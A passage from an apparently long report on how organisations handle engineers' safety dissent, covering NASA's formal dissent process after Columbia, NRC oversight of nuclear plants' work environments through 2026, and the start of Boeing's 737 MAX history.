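The board also criticised the ways staff could report problems. It wrote that dissenting views had difficulty moving up through NASA despite the confidential reporting system, which "supposedly encourages the airing of opinions". Staff seldom used the shuttle program's hazard reports, and managers sometimes ignored "time outs", which employees could call to stop work. One engineer in Virginia wanted to simulate a landing with two flat tyres, in case heat had damaged the wheels. He and a colleague in Houston at first ruled this out because the mission managers had not asked for it. They then looked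 into doing it after hours, because astronauts were using the simulator for training. He eventually ran the simulations, but sent the worst results only to his own managers and a few engineers in Houston.

A confidential report from Rocha could have reached headquarters well before the landing. But it would have gone to the safety office, whose head had already left the decision to the shuttle managers.

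### The comparison with the Navy

The US Navy started its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, two months after it lost the USS Thresher in 1963. The manager of a submarine program can't relax a safety requirement without approval from two other organisations, one that has final authority over technical requirements and another that checks compliance. By contrast, NASA's shuttle program controlled its own budget, schedule and safety waivers. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

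The board also admired Naval Reactors, which oversees the Navy's nuclear propulsion and had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Its leaders asked for minority opinions, and if nobody offered one, managers had to examine the issue critically themselves. Since 1996, more than 5,000 of its own people had attended its seminar on the Challenger accident, and senior NASA managers had recently attended the 143rd session.

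The comparison suggests but can't prove that separate authority made the Navy safer. The board chose the Navy programs because they had good records, and it acknowledged that their size, complexity and missions differed from NASA's. Its argument is stronger when applied to Ham's position. She was due to help manage the next shuttle launch, which NASA would have had to delay if foam turned out to be a serious problem. In an email on 21 January she called NASA's justification for flying after an earlier foam strike "lousy". She had to judge the danger to Columbia while worrying about the schedule. Under SUBSAFE, someone else would have decided the technical question.

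### A technical authority outside the project

NASA (2013) traces both its technical authorities and its protection of dissenting opinions to the board's report. The board had asked for an independent engineering authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar presentation at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, headquarters was to fund this authority directly, and the authority was to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA first planned to give "warrants" to independent engineers, but later chose something closer to Goddard's existing system, in which engineering and safety staff have their own management chains and funding.

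Under its current policy, NASA has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety, and health (NASA, 2023). A project manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs formal agreement from the relevant authorities. If the risk is to people, such as astronauts, they or their representatives must also agree. The project manager remains ultimately responsible for safety.

This arrangement is less independent than the board recommended. At Goddard, a project's lead systems engineer is also a technical authority for it, so an objection may first go to someone who helped make the disputed decision. The separate chains also meet near the top of NASA, where the Associate Administrator oversees both the programs and the technical authorities. The Associate Administrator can settle a dispute quickly but is also responsible for the programs' progress.

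NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), an internal review, kept the separate funding but called for improvements to the dissent process. In a follow-up plan, NASA (2018) set out to find gaps in the funding. It also planned to tell staff how to take a dissent to higher levels, evidently because it thought some still did not know 15 years after Columbia.

NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. Its engineers do their own tests and analyses of difficult technical problems, are funded separately from the projects they examine, and take requests for help from any NASA employee. Rocha's team would have benefited from such help, since it had too little data and a formula unsuited to the job. An appeal to a senior manager would not by itself have fixed either problem.

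### How a formal dissent works

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an early training presentation, warns staff that a dissenting opinion "is a big deal!" It does not count "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" as one. NASA has called the procedure Formal Dissent since 2020. As NASA and Hyde and colleagues describe it, it works like this:

1. Anyone, however junior, can file a dissent against a decision. The person must believe that the decision is not in NASA's best interest and is important enough for higher management to review. They must give a clear rationale and specifically ask NASA to record and resolve the dissent.
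2. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present the case together to the next level of management. A technical authority guides the dissenter through the process and makes sure that NASA documents the outcome.
4. A dissenter who is not satisfied can appeal, one level at a time, as far as NASA's Administrator. The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing.
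5. A manager who rejects the dissent has to explain why, both to the dissenter and to the managers above.

NASA forbids retribution against people who file a formal dissent. The procedure offers them no anonymity, but if NASA refuses their dissent, they learn the reasons and can challenge them, unlike people who use the confidential reporting system.

If this procedure had existed on 22 January 2003, ten days before the scheduled landing, Rocha could have filed a dissent against the refusal to request images. Drawing up the agreed facts would have shown Ham whose request she had cancelled. She would also have had to give a better reason for cancelling it than the lack of a "requirement" for images.

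But the process would have worked only if Rocha had been willing to file, and he had decided against even sending an email. Having to support his argument well could also have hurt him. Hyde and colleagues call the process "data-driven", and Rocha's complaint was that NASA would not let him collect the data. His best argument would have been that the team was using Crater far outside its tested range, which he could have shown without a photograph. A sensible reviewer would have accepted that argument, but another might have repeated the 2003 mistake of insisting on evidence of damage.

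### How much staff use it

Hyde and colleagues complain about "churn", their word for technical disagreements that drag on unresolved. In the most common kind, a program has accepted a risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody has filed a formal dissent. Hyde and colleagues treat this mainly as a distraction from the work. It is also a sign that some engineers with strong objections don't think a formal dissent is worth filing, or don't want the attention. In another kind, someone's threat to file delays a decision, which gives managers a reason to be wary of the procedure too.

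Some people do use NASA's formal dissent process. Each of the three presenters at Goddard discussed an example, one about a laser and another about the safe mode of XRISM, an X-ray telescope. NASA told its staff that many dissents had led to changes. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's comparison of US agencies' dissent channels, reports few public success stories. Both may be right, since a dispute about a telescope's safe mode rarely makes the news. But outsiders cannot easily check NASA's claim, and staff who never hear of a successful dissent have little reason to risk filing one.

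### Starliner

In June 2024 the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule. Several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing considered the capsule safe enough to bring them home, but NASA reviewed the flight data, ran ground tests and decided to return it empty. It landed safely that September, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, according to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA*.

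NASA required evidence that Starliner was safe before it would return the crew in it, which is where the Columbia board had wanted the burden of proof to lie. NASA was not confident of that, so the capsule came back without them, and its safe landing does not make the decision wrong. The choice was easier than the one in 2003 because NASA could use another spacecraft, whereas Columbia's managers had convinced themselves, without studying the question, that they could do nothing.

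NASA's investigators later criticised the decisions that had put the astronauts on board. On 19 February 2026 NASA published their 311-page report and classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia disasters. The investigators blamed "hardware failures, qualification gaps, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, which could "create a culture incompatible with human spaceflight" (quoted in *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*). He promised "leadership accountability" but did not say what it would involve. Boeing said the report would reinforce its efforts to improve the capsule, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

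Michael Roberto and two colleagues studied the Columbia accident and found that NASA's culture made it hard for technical experts to dissent and share bad news. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalled this finding and thought many of the same problems had recurred with Starliner. NASA's rules required the technical authorities to agree to the safety risks it was taking, but this check did not prevent the launch. Isaacman did not put all the blame on Boeing. The company had built Starliner, he said, but "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space."

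### The Artemis II heat shield

The argument about Orion, the capsule NASA uses for flights to the moon, began after Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight in late 2022. Orion's heat shield is designed to char as it protects the capsule, but on that flight it unexpectedly lost large chunks of charred material. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also reported unexpected melting and erosion in bolts between the capsule and its service module. When the report was published, engineers were still considering whether to change the shield's design or the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

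NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the heat shield and cracked it, as National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains. The more permeable parts of the shield, where gas could escape, had not lost material in the same way. A large part of the problem was "skip entry", in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then descends. NASA decided to keep the shield it had already built for Artemis II and shorten this phase. The change cut the distance the capsule would cover from 2,300 to about 1,700 nautical miles, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026).

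Critics thought this was not enough. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields at NASA, publicly argued that the agency did not understand the cracking well enough to put a crew behind the shield. On the day Artemis II landed, *It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right* (Gioino, 2026) still described the shield as faulty.

Four astronauts returned safely in the capsule on 10 April 2026. NASA's first inspection found that the heat shield "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified", according to Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2's Heat Shield Hold Up?* The commander, Reid Wiseman, had noticed a little char loss near the edge. As of September, the shield was still judged to have performed very well, and independent safety officials praised changes that NASA's leaders had made, according to *Raumfahrt* (2026).

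A single safe landing is weak evidence that the risk was low. The shuttle had flown 24 times before a booster seal failure destroyed Challenger, and NASA had justified further flights before Columbia's loss by citing 112 without dangerous foam damage. But NASA had a better case for Orion than for either shuttle. It had tested an explanation for the heat shield damage and changed the flight path to reduce it, and the shield then lost much less material. The safe landing still does not resolve the critics' objection to using a crewed flight to find out whether the explanation was right.

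## How the US nuclear regulator polices the freedom to raise concerns, 2002 to 2026

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had seeped through cracks and evaporated, leaving deposits of boric acid, which plants add to the water to help control the reactor. According to an NRC history of the event, the acid had eaten away the carbon steel until only a thin layer remained. The lid had held, and the hole had caused no trouble while the reactor was running. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Davis-Besse Leaked Reactor Cooling Water, Again* reports that the plant tolerated the leak and corrosion for about six years and that, by the NRC's account, the lid could have broken open and caused a cooling-water leak that nobody could stop.

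The NRC's resident inspector at the plant saw rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid during the refuelling shutdown of 2000, and GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) includes a picture of it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* lists the main reasons an NRC task force later gave for the corrosion going on so long. The plant had not given safety problems enough attention. The plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to learn from similar trouble elsewhere, and the NRC had judged the plant's performance without considering all the information available.

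The Union of Concerned Scientists names Davis-Besse and Millstone as plants that had severe safety problems because managers ignored workers or retaliated against them. At Davis-Besse, the task force's reasons fit ignoring workers better than retaliation. A confidential hotline would have added little to what the regulator's inspector had already seen.

The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, paid the NRC more than $5 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, and another $28 million to settle with the Department of Justice. It also agreed to keep the reactor shut until it had replaced the lid and changed the plant's safety culture. Before the restart, NRC inspectors examined the employee concerns program and a separate team FirstEnergy had set up to monitor the working environment (NRC 2004). In a later letter, the NRC (2004) found that FirstEnergy's measures had helped overall, although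 staff in certain departments had expressed negative views in a November 2003 survey. The reactor restarted in 2004. Until 2009, the NRC continued its extra inspections and reviewed 20 assessments by outside organisations.

Davis-Besse was only one reason the NRC then wrote down what it expected of plants. The agency had set up a task group on retaliation in April 2000, two years before anyone found the hole, and the group reported in September 2002. In March 2003 the commissioners told their staff to produce guidance on best practices, because the agency was still concerned about the working environment at both small and large facilities. The corrosion had a clearer effect on inspections. In August 2004 the commissioners approved changes that gave safety culture more weight in the NRC's routine reactor oversight, and the agency says it can now recognise sooner when a plant has stopped putting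 safety first.

### What the 2005 guidance recommends

The NRC issued the guidance in August 2005 as Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-18, a type of notice that plants don't have to answer or act on. Most of its advice concerns the ordinary route through supervisors and the corrective action program, rather than the concerns program. The NRC suggests putting paper forms and computer terminals around the site and letting people use them during working hours.

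The NRC's later guidance gives more attention to feedback than the 1996 policy did. It says someone should talk to the worker early to check that the concern has been understood, and again if the answer will take longer than expected. The process should be flexible enough to give an answer even to a worker who wants to stay anonymous. The NRC also suggests an appeal for workers who are not satisfied, which is similar to part of NASA's formal dissent process.

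Training is meant to help managers notice when a production target or maintenance schedule is making them less willing to listen. The guidance advises caution about rewarding people who raise concerns, because some workers would rather not have the attention. It recommends treating a worker's own report of a mistake as a mitigating circumstance, which is much weaker protection than an airline mechanic gets from ASAP. It also suggests interviewing departing employees, who may mention things they hadn't felt comfortable raising before.

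The guidance is most useful on discipline. Before a plant demotes or dismisses someone, its managers can check whether the person has raised a concern, whether the company knew about it and whether anything links the concern to the punishment. They can also look for warning signs, such as a supervisor in an unnecessary hurry or a sudden break with years of good appraisals. If a justified punishment might still look like retaliation to colleagues, the guidance suggests explaining the decision to the workforce, or suspending it while someone reviews it. The NRC holds a plant responsible for how its contractors treat their staff, as well as for how it treats its own, so plants should monitor their contractors too.

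### The industry's objection

The nuclear industry already had its own guide, NEI 97-05, from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the companies that run nuclear plants. NRC staff compared it with their own draft in *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2004). They agreed with much of it but found that it concentrated on running an effective concerns program, with less on managers' behaviour and contractors and nothing on how to detect and prevent retaliation.

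When the NRC published an outline of the guidance in February 2004, industry representatives replied that the industry should write any such guidance itself. The commissioners rejected this. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2004) records their instruction to the staff that there should be "no further discussion on whether to issue the document". In November, Charles Dugger of NEI (2004) wrote to the agency asking the commissioners to reconsider and objecting to much of the draft in case they did not.

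Dugger argued that the draft contained nothing new for large plants, and that the smaller companies that might learn from it couldn't afford to follow it. He expected inspectors to treat it as a standard regardless of its stated status. He quoted Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman, who had warned that regulating safety culture could lead companies to settle for the minimum and stop looking for better ideas. Dugger also objected that the draft would have senior managers review every disciplinary action above an oral reprimand. He said many of these actions had nothing to do with safety concerns, and reviewing them would distract the people responsible for running the plant safely.

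The NRC agreed to change the wording. It added that inspectors would not use the guidance to assess plants, and it let each company decide which disciplinary cases to review and who should review them. But it rejected another industry suggestion, that managers should step in only after somebody had alleged retaliation or when circumstances otherwise called for it. The staff answered that by the time a worker makes an allegation, the company has missed its chance to prevent the harm. The NRC had good reason to think so, since Millstone began such reviews only after it had punished two contractors and had to reverse the decision.

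One commenter pointed out that calling the NRC's suggestions "best practices" implied that someone had objectively shown that they worked, and nobody had. The NRC dropped the phrase from the title. The final version describes the suggestions as practices that have been effective "in some situations", based on inspections of troubled plants, reviews of successful ones and conversations with specialists.

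Another commenter wanted the NRC to make the guidance compulsory for every plant. The staff replied that their guidance documents cannot impose requirements.

### How a concern becomes an allegation

An inspector in a plant's quality assurance department, which checks other departments' work, might notice that the certificate for a batch of bolts doesn't match their markings. He tells his supervisor and logs the problem, but a week later someone closes the entry with a note that the bolts are fit for use. He suspects nobody looked at them.

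He goes to the concerns office. The NRC's 2014 leaflet *Environment for Raising Concerns* says the people who respond to concerns there should be competent to judge them. It also says plants should not discourage any method of raising a concern, so he could have called the NRC first. The office investigates and agrees with his managers. Soon afterwards his supervisor, tired of hearing about the bolts, stops offering him overtime.

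Now he does call the NRC. According to ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment*, he can speak to any NRC employee, including the resident inspector at his plant, or call a toll-free hotline. The agency assigns the case to a specific staff member. It counts his call as one allegation with two concerns, the bolts and the overtime, and handles them differently.

The NRC can inspect the bolts itself or ask the company to investigate and report back. If it suspects that someone knowingly accepted a false certificate, it treats the matter as possible wrongdoing and can refer it to its Office of Investigations. Wrongdoing covers deliberate violations and careless disregard of the rules.

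For the overtime, he first has to give the NRC facts that point to retaliation. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 sets out four things they have to indicate:

1. He engaged in protected activity.
2. His employer took an adverse action against him.
3. The people responsible for that action knew about the protected activity.
4. The protected activity was at least part of the reason for the action.

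Confidentiality can work against the inspector on the third point. If he had spoken only to the concerns office and it had kept his name secret, his supervisor could truthfully deny knowing who had raised the concern. But the inspector went to his supervisor first, so he can show that the supervisor knew.

The NRC then offers the worker and the company mediation by a neutral third party before it opens an investigation. Either side can leave the mediation, and the worker can then still ask for an investigation. If they settle, the NRC drops the matter and will not penalise the company for retaliation. About half of mediated cases have ended in a settlement. The agency argues that mediation limits the damage to the workplace faster than an investigation, which can take up to a year. The worker may well prefer it too, since it could spare him a separate claim at the Labor Department. But a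 settlement produces no official finding, so his colleagues, who saw him lose his overtime, may never learn whether the company did anything wrong.

The NRC can send inspectors to interview those colleagues and find out whether they are now keeping quiet too, using a procedure written for this purpose. If it concludes that a whole group has become afraid to speak up, it will typically send the company a chilling effect letter, which describes the problem and asks what the company will do about it. The NRC can send this letter without finding that the company has broken any rule.

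### The allegations of 2024

The NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, users of nuclear materials and suppliers in 2024, down from 268 the year before. Allegations had fallen from 2015 until 2021, when they began to rise. Over the five years to 2024, the agency substantiated about 22% of reactor concerns (18% in 2024 alone) and 47% of materials concerns. An unsubstantiated concern isn't necessarily false, since the NRC may have found too little evidence to confirm it.

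Retaliation was the largest single category of concern, although wrongdoing was larger when the NRC included falsified records and counterfeit parts. Companies reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns, often after starting their own investigations, so the NRC can learn little from those reports about whether workers feel free to speak.

By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation concerns from 2024, but it is too early to say whether this is good news for the industry or bad news for its workers. Only 41% of the retaliation concerns about reactors passed the four-part test. Of those that did, the NRC had closed about a quarter, and in 83% of the closed cases the worker had withdrawn after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. Most of the others that warranted an investigation were still open. People withdraw for many reasons, such as finding another job or not wanting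 a year-long dispute with an employer, and the NRC's figures don't show why these workers did. The NRC offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and eight of those offers led to an agreement to mediate. By mid-April 2025 one of the cases mediated that year had settled and two remained open.

To find plants where staff may be afraid to speak, the NRC counts allegations from "onsite sources", meaning current and former employees, contractors and anonymous callers. In 2024 the median plant had three such allegations. The agency takes a closer look at a site with one reactor if its count is more than 2.25 times the median. The threshold is three times the median for sites with two reactors, and 4.5 times for sites with three reactors or more than 1,000 people.

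A high count worries the NRC because a worker who trusts the company's own channels has less reason to call the regulator. In 2004 the industry called such statistics misleading because people go to the NRC for many reasons, some of them self-serving. The NRC's staff answered that the total across a whole workforce could still reflect the state of the plant, but they added a warning to the guidance that no single indicator was enough. The 2024 figures support that warning. Quad Cities in Illinois and Saint Lucie in Florida both exceeded the threshold. Inspectors talked to 179 people at Quad Cities and judged the environment adequate, but at Saint Lucie they found a chilled operations department.

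The NRC's newer *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* gives the following counts of onsite allegations. They differ slightly from those in the annual report, which lists 20 for Saint Lucie in 2024.

| Plant | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Watts Bar | 7 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Palisades | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

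A low count of allegations is even harder to interpret. Saint Lucie had only four in 2023, but in the first half of 2024 inspectors found that most of its operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers. At least some of this reluctance probably already existed in 2023.

### Saint Lucie and Watts Bar

Two inquiries at Saint Lucie in 2024 reached different conclusions. A routine inspection that ended on 28 June included interviews with 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. The inspectors concluded that staff felt free to raise concerns, although most interviewees were hesitant to use the concerns program. An NRC specialist in safety culture led the other inquiry, which interviewed about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors. This team found that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment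 in that department.

Both conclusions may be correct, because fear can be confined to one department and its managers. But an inspection that relied on the first 12 interviews would have produced a favorable report on the plant. The useful clue in those interviews was the remark about the concerns program, because an office that people hesitate to use can't do much for them when they have a problem with their managers.

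The concerns office's records also gave a misleading picture of retaliation at Saint Lucie. The office recorded no retaliation concerns in 2024, while the NRC received six, three times as many as in 2023. All six came from the plant's own employees, and half involved operations. The NRC closed them all without substantiating any, and a third of the employees chose not to pursue theirs. None of them seems to have considered the company's office the right place to take their claims, justified or not.

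The NRC sent no chilling effect letters in 2024, even to Saint Lucie. It relied on repeat inspections instead. In December its inspectors checked what the company had done, and in March 2025 they interviewed 29 more people, mostly from operations, and read two independent assessments. They found no new problems. Allegations fell to three that year. Given the interviews, the drop more likely reflects a real improvement, though without them it could equally have meant that people had given up on raising concerns.

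In March 2016 the NRC sent the Tennessee Valley Authority a letter saying that the operations department at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee had a chilled work environment. Workers at the plant had raised several thousand concerns with an outside firm in 1985. Ten years after the letter, the plant's record is still mixed, with onsite allegations rising again in 2026 after two years of decline.

The retaliation claims at Watts Bar are more worrying. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* counts only claims that pass the four-part test. Watts Bar had seven between January 2022 and June 2026, more than any other site except the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which had 12. Sequoyah, another Tennessee Valley Authority plant, had six. These claims are unproven, and the counts don't show whether any came from the department covered by the 2016 letter, but they do suggest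 that a chilling effect letter doesn't guarantee lasting improvement.

### The letter to Palisades

The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan closed in 2022. Its owner, Holtec International, is trying to make it the first US reactor to run again after closing for decommissioning. Onsite allegations rose as the work picked up, reaching 12 in the first nine months of 2026. Under the 2024 standard, more than 6.75 allegations in a year at a site with one reactor would have called for a closer look. But restart work also brings in many extra workers, and the threshold for a site with more than 1,000 of them would have been 13.5.

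On 20 July 2026 the NRC began inspecting the working environment at Holtec's Palisades plant, prompted by its routine inspections and other information. On 13 October it announced that it had issued Holtec a chilling effect letter (*NRC Issues Chilling Effect Letter to Holtec*, 2026). The letter, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), says that inspectors found no violations and that most staff felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns, but that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to use all the available channels for fear of retaliation.

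The inspectors found signs of trouble in the corrective action program, the employee concerns program and elsewhere, which had given the plant's leaders opportunities to recognise the problem. At least some workers had therefore used the official channels, but the leaders' attempts to fix the problem had not worked. An ineffective response is harder to fix than an unused hotline, because each concern raised without result gives colleagues a reason not to raise their own.

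The departments involved also matter, because supply chain staff buy the parts for a reactor and quality assurance staff check that parts and work meet the requirements. The NRC said it remained confident that the problem would not affect the restart, because the plant had other safeguards, including independent verification of work, supervision and cooperation between departments. It also found that staff throughout the plant followed procedures and understood their duty to stop and ask when in doubt. That confidence is reasonable up to a point, since a plant has many layers of checks. But quality assurance is one of those layers, so if its staff hesitate to report what they find, the others have to catch more, and supervisors are of limited help to people who fear retaliation.

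The NRC asked Holtec to tell the workforce about the letter and to have an independent organisation evaluate the environment. Within 30 days, by 12 November, Holtec was to send a plan covering five points:

1. What it would do immediately, while the evaluation was going on.
2. How the evaluators would be independent of the departments concerned.
3. How it would find out whether other departments had the same problem.
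4. What it would correct, and how it would measure the results.
5. How it would deal with the effectiveness of the corrective action program and the concerns program.

The NRC wanted to meet Holtec about two weeks after receiving the plan. It said it would make the company's response public, but no published response had been found by early December.

Like the Millstone order of 1996, these requests call for an outside evaluator and a written plan. They have much less force, because the Millstone order was a condition of restart. At Palisades, the NRC asked for a plan and said in the same letter that it expected no effect on the restart. Palisades was a less serious case, because inspectors found no uncorrected safety violations there, while Millstone had a record of them. Even so, the NRC gave up its best leverage over Holtec before it had seen the company's plan.

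The letter cites the 2005 guidance and the 1996 policy as describing what the NRC expects. Dugger had predicted that voluntary advice would turn into a standard. This has happened only to a mild degree, since the NRC did not penalise Holtec for departing from the guidance.

Holtec continued the restart. It had begun loading fuel at the end of August, while the inspectors were still at work, and announced a halt on 21 September after a fuel assembly tilted from its upright position. By 30 November it had finished loading and put the reactor head back on, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). NEIS, an Illinois campaign group that opposes the restart, published *"Nuclear Amateur Hour" Results in Trifecta of Problems* (2026) a week after the letter. It called the restart fast-tracked and pointed out that Holtec had never run a nuclear plant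 before. That inexperience is relevant here because Holtec has to build trust among the staff while it learns to operate a reactor.

### Fewer inspection hours

The NRC was changing while its inspectors were at Palisades. The ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan law, and Executive Order 14300 had required the agency to become more efficient. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for a leaner system of reactor oversight. Together with changes from 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, it cuts by 38% the hours spent on baseline inspections, the routine ones every plant receives.

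The NRC's reasons, given in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, are that plants have performed better since the current system began in 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of effort but produced few findings or safety benefits. Each operating plant will keep its two resident inspectors, but regional offices will send smaller teams less often, and inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews are enough. The NRC will also record fewer findings of very low safety significance, though plants must still correct every violation.

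Opponents of the Palisades restart already thought the NRC too lenient. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Double Standard*, Gundersen (2026) compared the inspections the NRC had required at Millstone and Turkey Point with those at Palisades. He wrote in April as an expert witness for groups fighting the restart, before the NRC had inspected the working environment at Palisades. His complaint is about equipment, but the same worry applies to workers' willingness to raise concerns. Some of the information that led the NRC to inspect Palisades in July came from baseline inspections. A routine inspection at Saint Lucie also recorded how little staff trusted the concerns program.

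The effect of the cut depends on which inspection hours the NRC removes. It has named engineering, emergency preparedness and radiation protection as areas for consolidation. If it keeps its interviews about raising concerns, the loss may be small. Hours are also an imperfect measure of oversight, since at Davis-Besse an inspector was on site and saw the rust. But remote interviews carry a risk, because a frightened worker can stop a resident inspector in a corridor but will find it harder to approach somebody who appears only on a screen in a meeting the company has arranged. Dropping minor findings from the record could also hide signs of gradual decline like those the NRC failed to connect before 2002.

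### Faster answers for the NRC's own dissenters

The NRC also has a formal process, the Differing Views Program, for its own engineers who disagree with their managers. An employee can file a "non-concurrence" while staff are still reviewing a question, or a "differing professional opinion" once the agency has taken a position. Staff use the program about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

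In March 2026 the NRC shortened the timetable sharply:

| Procedure | Before | Target since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days | 11 to 15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | A target of 135 business days, which the NRC did not always meet | 11 to 21 business days |

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that the agency had been slow to resolve these disputes and that many of them were "not all that safety significant". In the ADVANCE Act, Congress had told the agency to keep a dissent's effect on its schedule in proportion to the safety issue. The NRC now first checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. It also screens each case for significance and gives the important ones more resources. Staff who handle a dissent now work on it full-time until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal duties.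 King said these changes would not make the reviews less thorough.

A quick answer helps a dissenter, because one that arrives after six months may come too late to affect the decision. At NASA in 2003, Rodney Rocha would have needed an answer within about ten days. Giving reviewers time to concentrate on the case is an improvement whatever the deadline. The new procedure took an average of 7.5 business days in two trials, but both were non-concurrences. They don't show that 21 days is enough for a differing professional opinion, where the agency has already committed itself and a reviewer may need to commission new calculations.

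Screening is a greater risk than the deadlines are. The two sides often disagree about how much a problem matters, as they did over Challenger's seals and Columbia's foam. If the screeners start from the agency's existing view of the risk, they will give the fewest resources to the dissenter who thinks that view is wrong. The check for earlier decisions saves the NRC from arguing the same point twice, but it also means that an engineer with new evidence on an old question will first have to convince someone that the question is still open.

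## Warnings inside Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes, 2011 to 2019

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor had led the flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing employees had asked about this kind of failure in 2015 and 2016.

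The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of the questions Boeing employees raised. The committee investigated for 18 months and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and meeting notes quoted in the report are better evidence than the staff's conclusions about people's motives.

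### MCAS and the training Boeing wanted to avoid

In 2011 Boeing needed an aircraft to compete with Airbus's new fuel-efficient A320neo and believed it had no time to design one from scratch. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design that sits low to the ground. To fit the engines, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled. When the nose was already high, adding thrust tended to raise it further, and the aircraft could stall, meaning its wings would lose lift. In a steep test turn, the pilot's control column also slackened where the FAA requires a smooth response.

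Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It monitored the angle of attack, roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. Pilots who realised what was happening could stop it with two switches that cut the stabiliser's electrical power.

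On 30 March 2016 Boeing's program leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign approval and the request to the FAA.

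Boeing had a commercial reason to keep pilots' training short. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without time in a simulator, and the MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, called this a "design objective". A December 2011 contract required Boeing to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the penalty could have reached almost $400 million. In 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course. The FAA provisionally agreed in August 2016 and estimated that their computer-based course would take about two hours.

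This aim also affected how Boeing described MCAS. In 2013 a group of employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to "speed trim", a system the 737 already had.

### The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Before settling on this description, the group consulted an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who could make certification decisions on the FAA's behalf. The representative agreed with the plan, and the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard about it.

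The FAA has delegated certification work this way for more than 50 years, and regulators elsewhere do the same. The people who best understand a new system usually work for the company building it, and the FAA could not afford to hire enough experts of its own. But Boeing paid and supervised its authorised representatives, so they had to judge their employer's work.

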